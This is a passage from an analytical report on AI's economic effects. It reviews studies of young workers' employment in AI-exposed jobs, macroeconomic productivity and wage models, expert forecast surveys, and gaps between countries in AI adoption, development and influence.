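Wang and colleagues also found that employers changed the tasks within similar jobs. From the third quarter of 2023, these changes accounted for 39% of the fall in exposure, and a shift in which jobs firms advertised accounted for another 52%. Studies that give each occupation a fixed score miss the changes in tasks, so they may still count a job as highly exposed after the employer has removed many of the tasks that AI can do.

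### Interest rates, technology firms, education and remote work

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When Frank and colleagues allowed rates to affect exposed and less exposed jobs differently, the apparent effect of ChatGPT on unemployment risk was no longer significant. But this was a single episode in which rates and AI use rose at nearly the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

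Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for each occupation's past sensitivity to interest rates. This left the gap between the most and least exposed jobs almost unchanged, at about 18 percentage points. But their sensitivity scores mostly reflect goods-producing industries and may miss effects on office work. Tucker estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025. The gap in the payroll data also kept widening after rates had peaked, so high rates probably caused some of the decline but not most of it.

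A slump in the technology sector seems a weaker explanation. Software firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change in 2022 made employing developers more expensive. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations or technology firms, the results hardly changed. Customer service and clerical jobs are also highly exposed to AI, and neither the tax change nor the correction in software hiring would obviously affect them.

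Education is the most serious problem for the payroll finding. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the gap from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a larger sample, the gap fell from 19 to 6 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain few unexposed graduate jobs to compare with exposed ones.

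The authors respond that education may be part of how AI affects jobs. AI is good at written, standardised knowledge, which is much of what universities teach, so adjusting for education could remove part of the effect they want to measure. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which a general slump in graduate hiring would not explain. Still, if the graduate market weakened for other reasons, the effect of AI could be half the headline figure or less.

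Remote work is another possible explanation, because firms may find it harder to train beginners from a distance. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) found that adjusting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll records, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work mostly disappeared. The findings therefore depend heavily on the choice of data, and neither result settles the question.

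### How the payroll finding compares with national figures

The ADP sample contains too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between young people in the most and least exposed jobs was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the survey, a result consistent with no gap.

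In professional, information and financial services the two sources agree closely, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did well in the national survey. Changes to the survey's population weights explain some of the difference. Young office workers may also have found jobs at schools and hospitals outside the ADP sample. The payroll records would then reflect the jobs they failed to get at private firms but not the ones they found elsewhere.

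In January 2026 the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, published its own check using the Current Population Survey. Its economists found that higher AI exposure was associated with falling employment only among younger workers, and that the effect on total unemployment was slight. According to *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, employment fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the labour force, as students do when they graduate. This supports the payroll finding about hiring and helps explain why unemployment claims show so little effect, since people who have not started looking for work do not count as unemployed.

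### What earlier job losses did to workers

In the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, Bengio cited estimates that people who lose their jobs involuntarily earn 5–30% less for as long as 20 years, even after they find new work. The edition's mortality figures come from *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), in which Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched Pennsylvania employment records from the 1970s and 1980s to death records.

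Among men who had been with their employer for years, death rates were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. Twenty years later, their annual risk of death was still 10–15% higher. If two in every 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, three or four would die in the first year after losing their jobs. A measure of lost income would not capture these large harms.

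The findings probably apply best to experienced workers whose skills lose value, like the six translators dismissed by the hypothetical agency. They could understate the harm if AI reduced demand for a whole occupation, because a dismissed translator could not simply join another agency. But the Pennsylvania workers lost their jobs in a region with a declining industrial economy, and a translator in a growing city may have better options.

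So far, the American records mostly concern young people whom firms did not hire. These people have no long career to lose, so the Pennsylvania figures do not apply to them. A closer precedent would be people who leave education during a recession and start their careers late or in worse jobs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early, suggestive evidence from California unemployment claims that graduates in exposed jobs are laid off at higher rates. If layoffs of experienced staff became common, the older research would be much more relevant.

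### Whether "mixed" still describes the evidence

| Study | Data | Comparison | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui, Reshef and Zhou | One freelance platform | Writing against less affected work | First four months after ChatGPT | Writing jobs down 2%, writers' earnings down 5.2% |
| Gimbel and colleagues | US household survey | Jobs by exposure and AI use | To 2025 | No link with total employment |
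| Klein Teeselink | British firms | Firms by exposure | Before and after ChatGPT | Slower hiring, especially of juniors |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish survey and official records | Users against non-users, and their workplaces | To December 2024 | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |
| Tucker | US employer records | Industries by exposure | To mid-2025 | Employment of 22–24-year-olds down 12% in the most exposed fifth |
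| Frank and colleagues | US unemployment claims and online profiles | Jobs by exposure, before and after ChatGPT | To October 2025 for claims | Decline began in early 2022 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll records | Young workers by exposure | To June 2026 | Gap of 19%, with none for experienced workers |

The freelance, Yale and British studies, the 2025 version of the Danish study and the payroll study with its 13% figure were available when the 2026 edition appeared. For Denmark, the edition cites an earlier paper by Humlum and Vestergaard about who uses ChatGPT, but the result the edition describes matches their later work. The critique by Frank and colleagues and Tucker's paper came out after the edition's evidence deadline but were public by July 2026, when the UN panel wrote that research allowed no clear conclusion about labour-market effects.

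The American studies now agree on more than the word "mixed" suggests, although it was a fair summary in February 2026. Payroll records, official employer records and the household survey all show young people's employment falling behind in jobs exposed to AI, mainly because firms hire fewer of them. The size of the gap is much less certain, since estimates from the ADP data and the American Community Survey differ. Evidence on pay is more consistent and shows little change so far among employees.

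The cause of the decline is still in dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in a summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible. AI probably explains some of the decline, given the freelance results and the link with automated tasks. It is unlikely to explain all of it, given how early the decline began and the effect of adjusting for education.

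Most of these records also reflect the chatbots of 2023 to 2025. Only the payroll data extend well into 2026, when use of coding agents grew quickly, and those data cannot show which employers had adopted the agents. The Danish design could identify those employers, but it would need a new survey.

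## Economic models and expert forecasts

Employment records show only what AI has done so far, so the assessments rely on economic models and expert surveys to forecast the next decade. The United Nations panel writes that macroeconomic forecasts "span an order of magnitude", from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years to 5–7% more output. It then adds a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold, an increase of about 900%. With this scenario included, the range is much wider than an order of magnitude, since 900% is more than a hundred times 7%.

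The forecasts also measure different things. The lowest, from Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), is for total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital. The middle one, by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, is for total output (GDP). The tenfold rise comes from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a theoretical work on AI that could do every task a person can. The panel compares all three with a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

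| Source | Quantity | Place and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Added TFP | United States, ten years | At most 0.66% |
| Briggs and Kodnani | Added GDP | World, a decade | 7% |
| Korinek and Suh | Output as automation nears completion | Imaginary economy, no dates | About 11 times higher |
| Karger and colleagues | Annual TFP growth from all causes | United States, average to 2030 | 1.2% |

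### How Acemoglu gets less than 1%

Acemoglu starts from Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. If 5% of the economy's spending goes on a certain kind of work and AI makes that work 20% cheaper, overall productivity rises by 1% (5% of 20%). The estimate therefore needs only three inputs:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving

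For the share AI can affect, Acemoglu uses about 20% of the economy, based on the exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs*. The share worth automating within ten years, 23%, comes from a study of computer vision. The saving in labour costs, 27%, is the average of two early experiments: 40% for professionals writing with ChatGPT and 14% for customer support agents. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving in total cost is about 14.4%. Multiplying the three gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, or about 0.66%. (The UN panel's reference list gives 0.71%, the figure in an earlier draft.)

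Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the result. The first row below uses Acemoglu's inputs, and the other rows use invented inputs to show how much the result can change.

| Tasks AI can affect | Share worth automating | Saving in labour cost | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 46% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 27% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% | 3.6% |
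| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.7% |

The 23% is probably the weakest input. Firms can rent a chatbot, but to use a vision system they often have to install cameras and train a model for their own products. Other economists have made similar calculations with higher inputs. According to Karger and colleagues, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Acemoglu's figure works out at about 0.07 points a year.

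Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. AI may save less on work such as diagnosing an unusual illness. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to 0.53%.

The formula also has limits that no choice of inputs can fix. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Acemoglu lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity. The headline figure covers two of them, automating more tasks and helping workers with the rest. It leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do, as well as new tasks and products. Hulten's theorem is also only accurate for fairly small changes, so it is poorly suited to studying an economy transformed by AI. Citing the small result as evidence against transformation would be circular, because the method assumes that the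 changes are small.

### The Goldman Sachs estimate

In a footnote, the United Nations panel gives two Goldman Sachs figures: a 7% rise in world GDP, worth about $7 trillion, and an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade. They are not directly comparable, because the second is for labour productivity in the United States and its decade begins only once adoption is widespread. It compounds to 16% over ten years, more than double the GDP figure.

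The starting date explains much of the gap with Acemoglu, who estimates what firms will find worth adopting in the next ten years, while Briggs and Kodnani estimate what happens after most firms have adopted AI. In Acemoglu's formula, a TFP gain of about 7% requires inputs like those in the last row of the table. A GDP gain of that size would require somewhat lower inputs, because firms usually invest more when technology improves, which raises GDP by more than TFP.

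In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of the published range of estimates with a single model. They varied how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves per task, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear. In their modest scenario, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI, slightly above what Acemoglu's estimate implies. In the substantial scenario it is 8.3% higher, in line with the forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. In the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, it is 32% higher.

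This suggests that the low and middle forecasts differ mainly in their inputs and less in their economic theory. The paper gives no probabilities for the three scenarios. Its publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to a company that sells AI, but the model's equations are public and anyone can change the inputs.

### Why wages can rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh examine how wages change as machines become able to do more tasks. They find that the effect depends on whether the supply of workers or of machines limits production.

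Suppose a product requires equal amounts of ten tasks, and an economy has 100 workers plus machines that can do the work of 400. With no tasks automated, ten workers do each task, the economy makes 10 units, and each worker earns 0.1 units. Once machines can do seven of the tasks, the workers move to the other three, with about 33 on each. The machines have more than enough capacity to match them, so output rises to 33 units. Workers are the bottleneck, so firms compete to hire them and the wage rises to 0.33 units.

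If machines can do nine tasks, they can supply only 44 units of each, so the one remaining task doesn't need all 100 workers. Some workers therefore go back to tasks that machines also do, where each worker is worth no more than a machine. Output is 50 units, but the wage is back to 0.1.

Korinek and Suh's model is less rigid, since firms can partly make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. In one illustration there is ten times as much capital as labour. Their formula gives these results, with output and the wage both starting at 1:

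| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage falls by about 85% from its peak, while the share of tasks that machines can do rises by only nine percentage points.

This illustration seems to be the source of the UN panel's figures, but the panel describes it loosely, saying that the labour share falls from around 60% toward zero once automation passes about 80% of tasks. In the illustration, the labour share starts at 100% and ends at 9%. The share does approach zero in the paper's simulations of growth over time, but those start from 66%. The threshold of about 80% also depends on the assumed amount of capital. When Korinek and Suh assume equal amounts of capital and labour, workers stop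 being scarce once 50% of tasks are automated, and full automation only doubles output. The result illustrates how the model works and has no date or probability attached.

### The race between automation and investment

Investment can reverse a fall in wages as long as some tasks still need people. If firms in the ten-task economy built enough machines to do the work of 1,800 people, and nine tasks were automated, the machines could supply 200 units of each. The 100 workers on the last task would again limit output, this time to 100 units, and the wage would be 1.0, ten times the original. If machines could do the tenth task too, no amount of investment would help, because a worker would never be worth more than a machine.

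Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulate four versions of it:

- If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year indefinitely.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
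- If AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail remains, wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year.

Wages depend on the speed of automation as well as its extent. With the values used in these simulations, faster automation raises long-run wage growth as long as the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by less than 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth but wages still rise, and above 18% they collapse.

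These thresholds are only as certain as the assumptions behind them. In the two scenarios with full automation, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, a figure that follows almost directly from the assumption that a machine produces half its own value every year. Korinek and Suh show that other assumptions can reverse the results. If production needs a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

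### The productivity J-curve

The United Nations panel notes that AI has improved quickly while evidence of its effect on national productivity remains weak. It explains this with the "productivity J-curve", a theory Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson published in 2021. Firms have to retrain staff, organise data and redesign their work before they can benefit from a new general-purpose technology. Official statistics record the cost of this effort but mostly do not count its results as an investment.

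A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to preparing its data and processes for AI, so output drops to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%. When they finish, the 100 employees produce 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, although the firm is only 20% more productive than at the start. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth during the preparation and overstate it afterwards.

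The theory is plausible, but weak productivity figures are not evidence for it, because they would look the same if AI had little effect. A better test would be whether firms are spending heavily on reorganisation. The panel concludes only that weak effects now do not rule out large ones later.

Bottlenecks are another reason why gains on single tasks may not add up to equally large gains overall. The panel cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti on how the slowest steps in production can hold back even very capable systems. The coding data fit this idea, since the amount of code written has increased much more than the amount of software released. Unlike reorganisation costs, which fade with time, a bottleneck remains until someone automates the slow step or finds a way round it.

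### What the surveyed experts expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it, so those with a strong interest in AI may be over-represented. The economists who took part were also younger and more likely to be European than the invited group. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little.

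Respondents forecast the US economy as they expected it to develop, and then again on the assumption of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave it a probability of 14%, against 47% for moderate and 39% for slow progress. Their median forecasts were:

| | Recent level | 2030, expected | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, expected | 2050, rapid AI |
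|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The UN panel misreads the 1.2% as AI's contribution to TFP growth. The figure is total TFP growth, which was already close to 1% in 2025, so AI's contribution is therefore about 0.2 percentage points a year. That is about three times Acemoglu's estimate, whereas the full 1.2% would be eighteen times his estimate. The panel's figure of 1.9–2.0% for rapid progress is also total growth, and the range covers the medians of the four groups.

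Population ageing accounts for part of the forecast fall in labour force participation to 55% by 2050. Even with slow AI progress, the economists expected 59.2%. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference of about four points, equivalent to roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. But the participation rate includes people who are looking for work, so it would not fall if AI left millions of people unemployed but still applying for jobs.

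The economists also expected the wealthiest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth by 2050 under rapid AI progress, up from 71% in 2023. According to a summary of the survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), this would be the highest share since 1939.

The economists' forecasts by occupation don't follow the exposure indices. Under rapid progress, they expected office and professional jobs to keep about a fifth of the labour force until 2050, while skilled trades and industrial jobs fell from 13% to 8%. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between the occupations that economists expected to grow by 2030 and the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. Either the economists think exposure is a poor predictor of job losses, or they expect robots to advance faster than is reflected in the indices, which mostly concern software.

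There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. When the researchers combined the economists' full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress, labour force participation ran from about 45% to 65%. The upper end is above today's level, and the lower end would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

### What the experts disagree about

The United Nations panel relies on the survey by Karger and colleagues for its view that experts disagree mainly about how labour markets absorb AI. Differences between the scenarios for AI progress accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts, according to the summary that Marginal Revolution quotes.

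For example, three economists might forecast growth of 0%, 2% and 4% if AI improves slowly, and 1%, 3% and 5% if it improves rapidly. Each economist's forecast differs by one percentage point between the scenarios, but the highest and lowest forecasts would still be four points apart if the economists knew which scenario was true.

The panel's conclusion is too strong for the forecasts that reach 2050, though it is more convincing for those that stop at 2030. The scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030 but not in the following 20 years. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may still expect very different AI capabilities in 2050, and the calculation would count this as disagreement within a scenario.

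Answers also seem to depend on how the question is asked. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about GDP growth, the median answer for 2030 was 2.4%, much the same as today. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much it will save. They put the median answers into their model, which projected GDP in 2030 about 8% higher than without AI. People may expect a great deal from AI without working out what it would mean for the economy, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

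### The shift from wages to capital

Whether AI lowers the labour share depends largely on how easily machines can replace workers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that the simplest standard growth model assumes a fixed labour share, so no new technology can change it in that model. Economists moved to more flexible models partly because the share had fallen in many rich countries since the 1980s.

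In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. If GDP without AI would have been 100, workers would have received 60 and owners of capital 40. With AI, GDP is 132, of which workers receive about 59 and owners about 73, so practically the whole gain goes to owners. If capital income is distributed like wealth in the United States, the richest tenth of households receives about 70% of that gain.

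The model has this result because building capital takes time. When AI raises the demand for chips, power stations and data centres faster than firms can build them, those who already own them earn more. In the long run, firms can build as much capital as they need, and in the standard model the gains then go to wages. Korinek and Suh show that this long-run result depends on there being tasks that only people can do.

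Models disagree even about whether AI will increase or reduce inequality among workers. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report cites an IMF simulation in which widespread AI adoption increases the wage gap between high-paid and low-paid occupations in advanced economies by 10% within a decade. A gap of $30 an hour, for instance, would become $33. The IMF's researchers assume that AI mostly complements well-paid professionals.

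Korinek and colleagues assume almost the reverse. In their extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations, which include managers and professionals as well as clerks, is 11.5% lower than without AI. Pay in all other occupations is 34% higher, because output grows and people are still needed to do the work. For example, an office worker who would have earned $40 an hour without AI would earn about $35, and a manual worker who would have earned $25 would earn about $34. This nearly closes the pay gap between them, but the gap between workers and owners widens.

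The wage figures in this scenario also understate the harm to displaced workers. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. The model assumes that those who move to a new occupation immediately earn its full wage, but in the past, people who lost their jobs often earned less for many years.

### What the progress of 2026 has overtaken

Acemoglu's inputs are based on AI from 2023 or earlier. The discount for tasks that are hard to learn also looks less justified now that the United Nations panel lists expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science among AI's capabilities. An update would need to raise the share of tasks AI can affect, and probably the savings as well. It is unclear by how much, because few experiments have measured the savings from agents outside software and customer support.

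Some of the survey's scenarios also became outdated quickly. In the slow-progress scenario described by Karger and colleagues, AI could by 2030 do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it could do almost all of those that take five days. In July 2026 the UN panel expected agents to complete programming tasks of days or weeks "soon" if the current rate of improvement continued. The slow scenario is therefore probably obsolete for software. But the scenarios also include physical work, such as robots that do the dishes as quickly as people, and they require AI to be as cheap and reliable as a human.

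Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Ben Casselman of the *New York Times*, who reports that most economists still see little evidence of disruption from AI but now take seriously the possibility that it could come soon. They also worry that policymakers are not ready.

Progress in AI has done less to undermine the assumption of slow adoption, which was the economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth despite better AI. They pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. AI has spread much faster than either. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas electricity took decades to reach most households. But people can start using a chatbot without their employer changing anything, and the J-curve concerns the slower work of reorganising firms. There is still little evidence on how quickly that is happening. Alibaba handed customer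 chats to an agent within months, but most organisations in the 2025 survey were not yet scaling agents up.

Progress in software has not removed the bottleneck of physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave robotics out of their model, which is largely why they do not extend it beyond 2030. They also find that AI speeds up research only a little by then, because research still depends on physical tasks such as running experiments. Full automation in Korinek and Suh's sense would require machines to do these tasks as well.

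The muted employment figures of 2026 cannot yet show which scenario is right, because the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios modelled by Korinek and colleagues differ little until after 2027.

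## Measures of the gap between countries

The forecasts of growth and wages mostly concern the United States, so they are of little use for measuring the gap between rich and poor countries. The "AI divide" consists of three gaps, in using, building and influencing AI, and a country can lead in one and lag in another. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters but ranks 21st in AI use, well behind France and Spain. The United Arab Emirates ranks first in use, but American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

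### Using AI

The 2026 edition of the Safety Report (Bengio et al.) uses Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15–64 who use generative AI. The share was more than half in Singapore and the Emirates, but less than a tenth in many poorer countries. Use has grown since. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the Emirates at 70.1% and Singapore at 63.4%. For the second quarter, the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reports 73.3% for the Emirates, 64.3% for Singapore and a world average of 18.8%.

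Microsoft also compares the Global North (broadly, rich countries) with the Global South (broadly, poorer ones). The latest figures in this table come from a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
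| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the gap is widening and that adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points. But relative to where each group started, adoption has grown at nearly the same rate since the first half of 2025, by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Because the North started from a higher level, similar relative growth widens the gap in percentage points. The South therefore isn't catching up, but the figures don't show that it is falling further behind in relative terms.

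Much of the gap in AI use comes from internet access, which about 90% of people have in the North and 66% in the South. Among people who are online, roughly 31% use AI in the North and 23% in the South. Raising internet access in the South to the North's level would close nearly half of the gap if newly connected people used AI as much as those already online. They would probably use it less, since people still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling.

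Twelve of the fifteen economies where AI use has grown fastest since June 2025 are in Asia, and Microsoft attributes this partly to better performance in Asian languages. Use in South Korea jumped after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. Growth rates can mislead, however. Use grew by 43% in South Korea and 36% in Thailand, but the increase was about eleven percentage points in South Korea and only three in Thailand.

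### How reliable the adoption figures are

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft researchers estimate the number of people who use AI in a country, most of whom the company cannot observe. They start with the share of Windows users who visit AI sites such as ChatGPT or Gemini, excluding anyone who uses the computer for less than 90 minutes a month. They scale this share by the number of people in the country who have a computer or tablet. Then they estimate how many people use AI on a phone, based on the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, and subtract those who probably use it on both.

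In a hypothetical country where 4% of people use AI on a computer and mobile traffic is twice desktop traffic, the method assumes that 8% use AI on a phone. After removing the overlap between the two groups, it estimates that 11.7% of people use AI. About two thirds of that figure depends on the assumption that AI use splits between phones and computers as other web use does. The estimates are therefore weakest where most people go online by phone, as they do in many poor countries.

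Several adjustments also make countries look more alike than they may be:

- Where few Windows users agree to share data, as in parts of Europe, the researchers blend the country's figure with the world average.
- The country with the fewest computers per person gets a scaling factor of 0.1, even if only one person in 100 has a computer. Without this floor, its estimate could be ten times lower.
- Countries with little data share a regional figure. One group includes Ethiopia, Somalia, Tanzania and Uganda, which differ a good deal.

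Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values for this reason. A map of the data can appear to show a separate measurement for each of these countries when it does not.

Misra and colleagues also caution that data are limited for Russia, Iran and, in part, China. Russia and Iran nevertheless appear on Microsoft's list of the fastest-growing economies. China affects the averages more because it has more than a fifth of the working-age people in the Global South. If its true rate were ten points higher than Microsoft's estimate, the South's average would rise by over two points, and the gap would shrink by almost a fifth.

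A more accurate count of users would still not measure economic benefit, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. An OECD analysis, *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, provides a useful second source by using web traffic instead of Windows data, but chatbot visits don't measure the value of the work either.

### Building AI

The second gap is in research and development. In the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, Bengio called it the "AI R&D divide" and traced it to differences in computing power, talent, money and infrastructure.

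According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Investment is also concentrated in the United States, where five large technology companies invest about three times as much as the rest of the world combined.

The 75% figure covers only clusters that researchers know about. If Chinese companies or governments disclose less than American ones, the figure for China's share is too low. The measure also counts machines by location, not by who owns or uses them. Microsoft, for instance, announced a $1 billion plan that includes a data centre campus in Kenya. The campus would raise Kenya's share of computing power even if an American company decided who could use it. If a Kenyan start-up rents machines in Virginia, their computing power counts towards the United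 States' share.

Counting models gives a similar ranking but a smaller American lead. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, compared with 35 in China and 13 in all other countries. The American share was 55%, almost the same as the 56% that Bengio reported for 2023. This count gives modest and world-leading models equal weight, so it probably understates how far ahead the leaders are.

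High costs keep most countries from training leading AI models. In late 2024 a top chip for training AI cost $20,000–30,000, and developers typically used thousands or tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. Ten thousand chips would cost $200–300 million, excluding electricity, buildings and staff. Countries such as Nigeria would also have to spend billions on power grids and internet networks.

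AI talent tends to go where the computing power is. The United States has the largest share of elite AI researchers and attracts more from abroad than any other country. Researchers in poorer countries often need foreign partners to get computing time or publish in leading venues, and visa rules and costs keep some from attending the main conferences. There are exceptions, such as India, where Bengio cites a 263% increase in the concentration of skilled AI talent since 2016.

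It is unclear what would narrow the R&D divide. If a government trains engineers without buying computers, they may emigrate, but if it buys the computers first, it may have nobody to use them. Bengio found no evidence that training programmes in poorer countries had led to more significant AI models, and little evidence on the benefits of investing in AI infrastructure. Researchers tend to measure output by papers in English-language journals and conferences, so they may miss work in other languages.

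### Data labelling

The counts of chips and models leave out many of the people in poorer countries who help build AI. Developers need workers to collect, clean and label data, and to rate a model's answers so it can learn which ones people prefer. Large technology companies often outsource these jobs through specialist firms. The 2025 edition calls this labour "ghost work" because users of the finished product rarely see it.

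Data labelling gives people in low- and middle-income countries a way to earn money from AI. But Bengio describes short contracts, erratic hours, heavy workloads and few protections, and says platforms move between countries in search of cheaper labour. Some workers have to view graphic material to train models to recognise it, and this can cause post-traumatic stress disorder and other lasting mental harm.

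This harm comes from producing AI, whereas the other labour effects in the assessments come from using it to automate work. It also shows why a developer's location is a poor guide to who contributes to AI. If workers in a low-income country rate thousands of answers for an American company, the resulting model counts as American.

The 2025 edition doesn't estimate how many people do data labelling or what they earn, so it is hard to judge how much the industry matters to any country's economy. The United Nations panel reports that developers are turning to synthetic data and automated feedback because high-quality human labels are scarce, so the work may not last. Countries that hoped to start with labelling and move up to better-paid AI work could lose that starting point, and the workers who remain may get the most difficult or disturbing material.

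### Influencing AI

The third gap is the hardest to measure. The United Nations panel concludes that most member states depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. For example, a ministry may have excellent access to a foreign chatbot but no say over what it refuses to answer, how well it handles the country's languages, or whether the developer will withdraw it next year.

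The panel writes that many advanced economies, like poorer countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that most of their governments have too few technical staff. Norway, where nearly half of working-age people use AI, could therefore be closer to a poorer country in technical expertise than its adoption rate suggests.

The best available numbers concern participation in AI governance. The United Nations panel cites a finding by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions on governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

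These are weak measures of influence. A country can send a delegate to every meeting without changing any developer's decisions, and publishing a strategy is much easier than carrying it out. The number of governments that can test a model before their citizens start using it, or persuade a developer to fix a fault, would be more informative. "Most" is the panel's judgement, and dependence, unlike computing power, has no agreed unit.

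Lack of influence can also make AI less safe to use. Models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English, and their safeguards may not fit local forms of crime. The United Nations panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A developer that tests mainly for bank fraud in English could easily miss it.

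### How AI could widen income gaps

According to the assessments, AI could widen the income gap between countries because rich countries have more of the office and professional jobs in which it can raise productivity. The IMF classes 60% of jobs in advanced economies as highly exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries. Rich countries also have better internet access and more skilled workers, so their firms can use AI sooner.

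Second, capital may follow these gains. If automation makes a warehouse in Germany more profitable, an investor may build there instead of opening a factory in Bangladesh. Bangladeshi workers would then have less equipment and fewer employers competing for them, which would hold back their wages even if no local firm used AI.

Third, firms may send less work abroad. For decades poorer countries have exported services such as customer support and copywriting because their workers cost less. Invented figures for a support company illustrate how AI can weaken this advantage:

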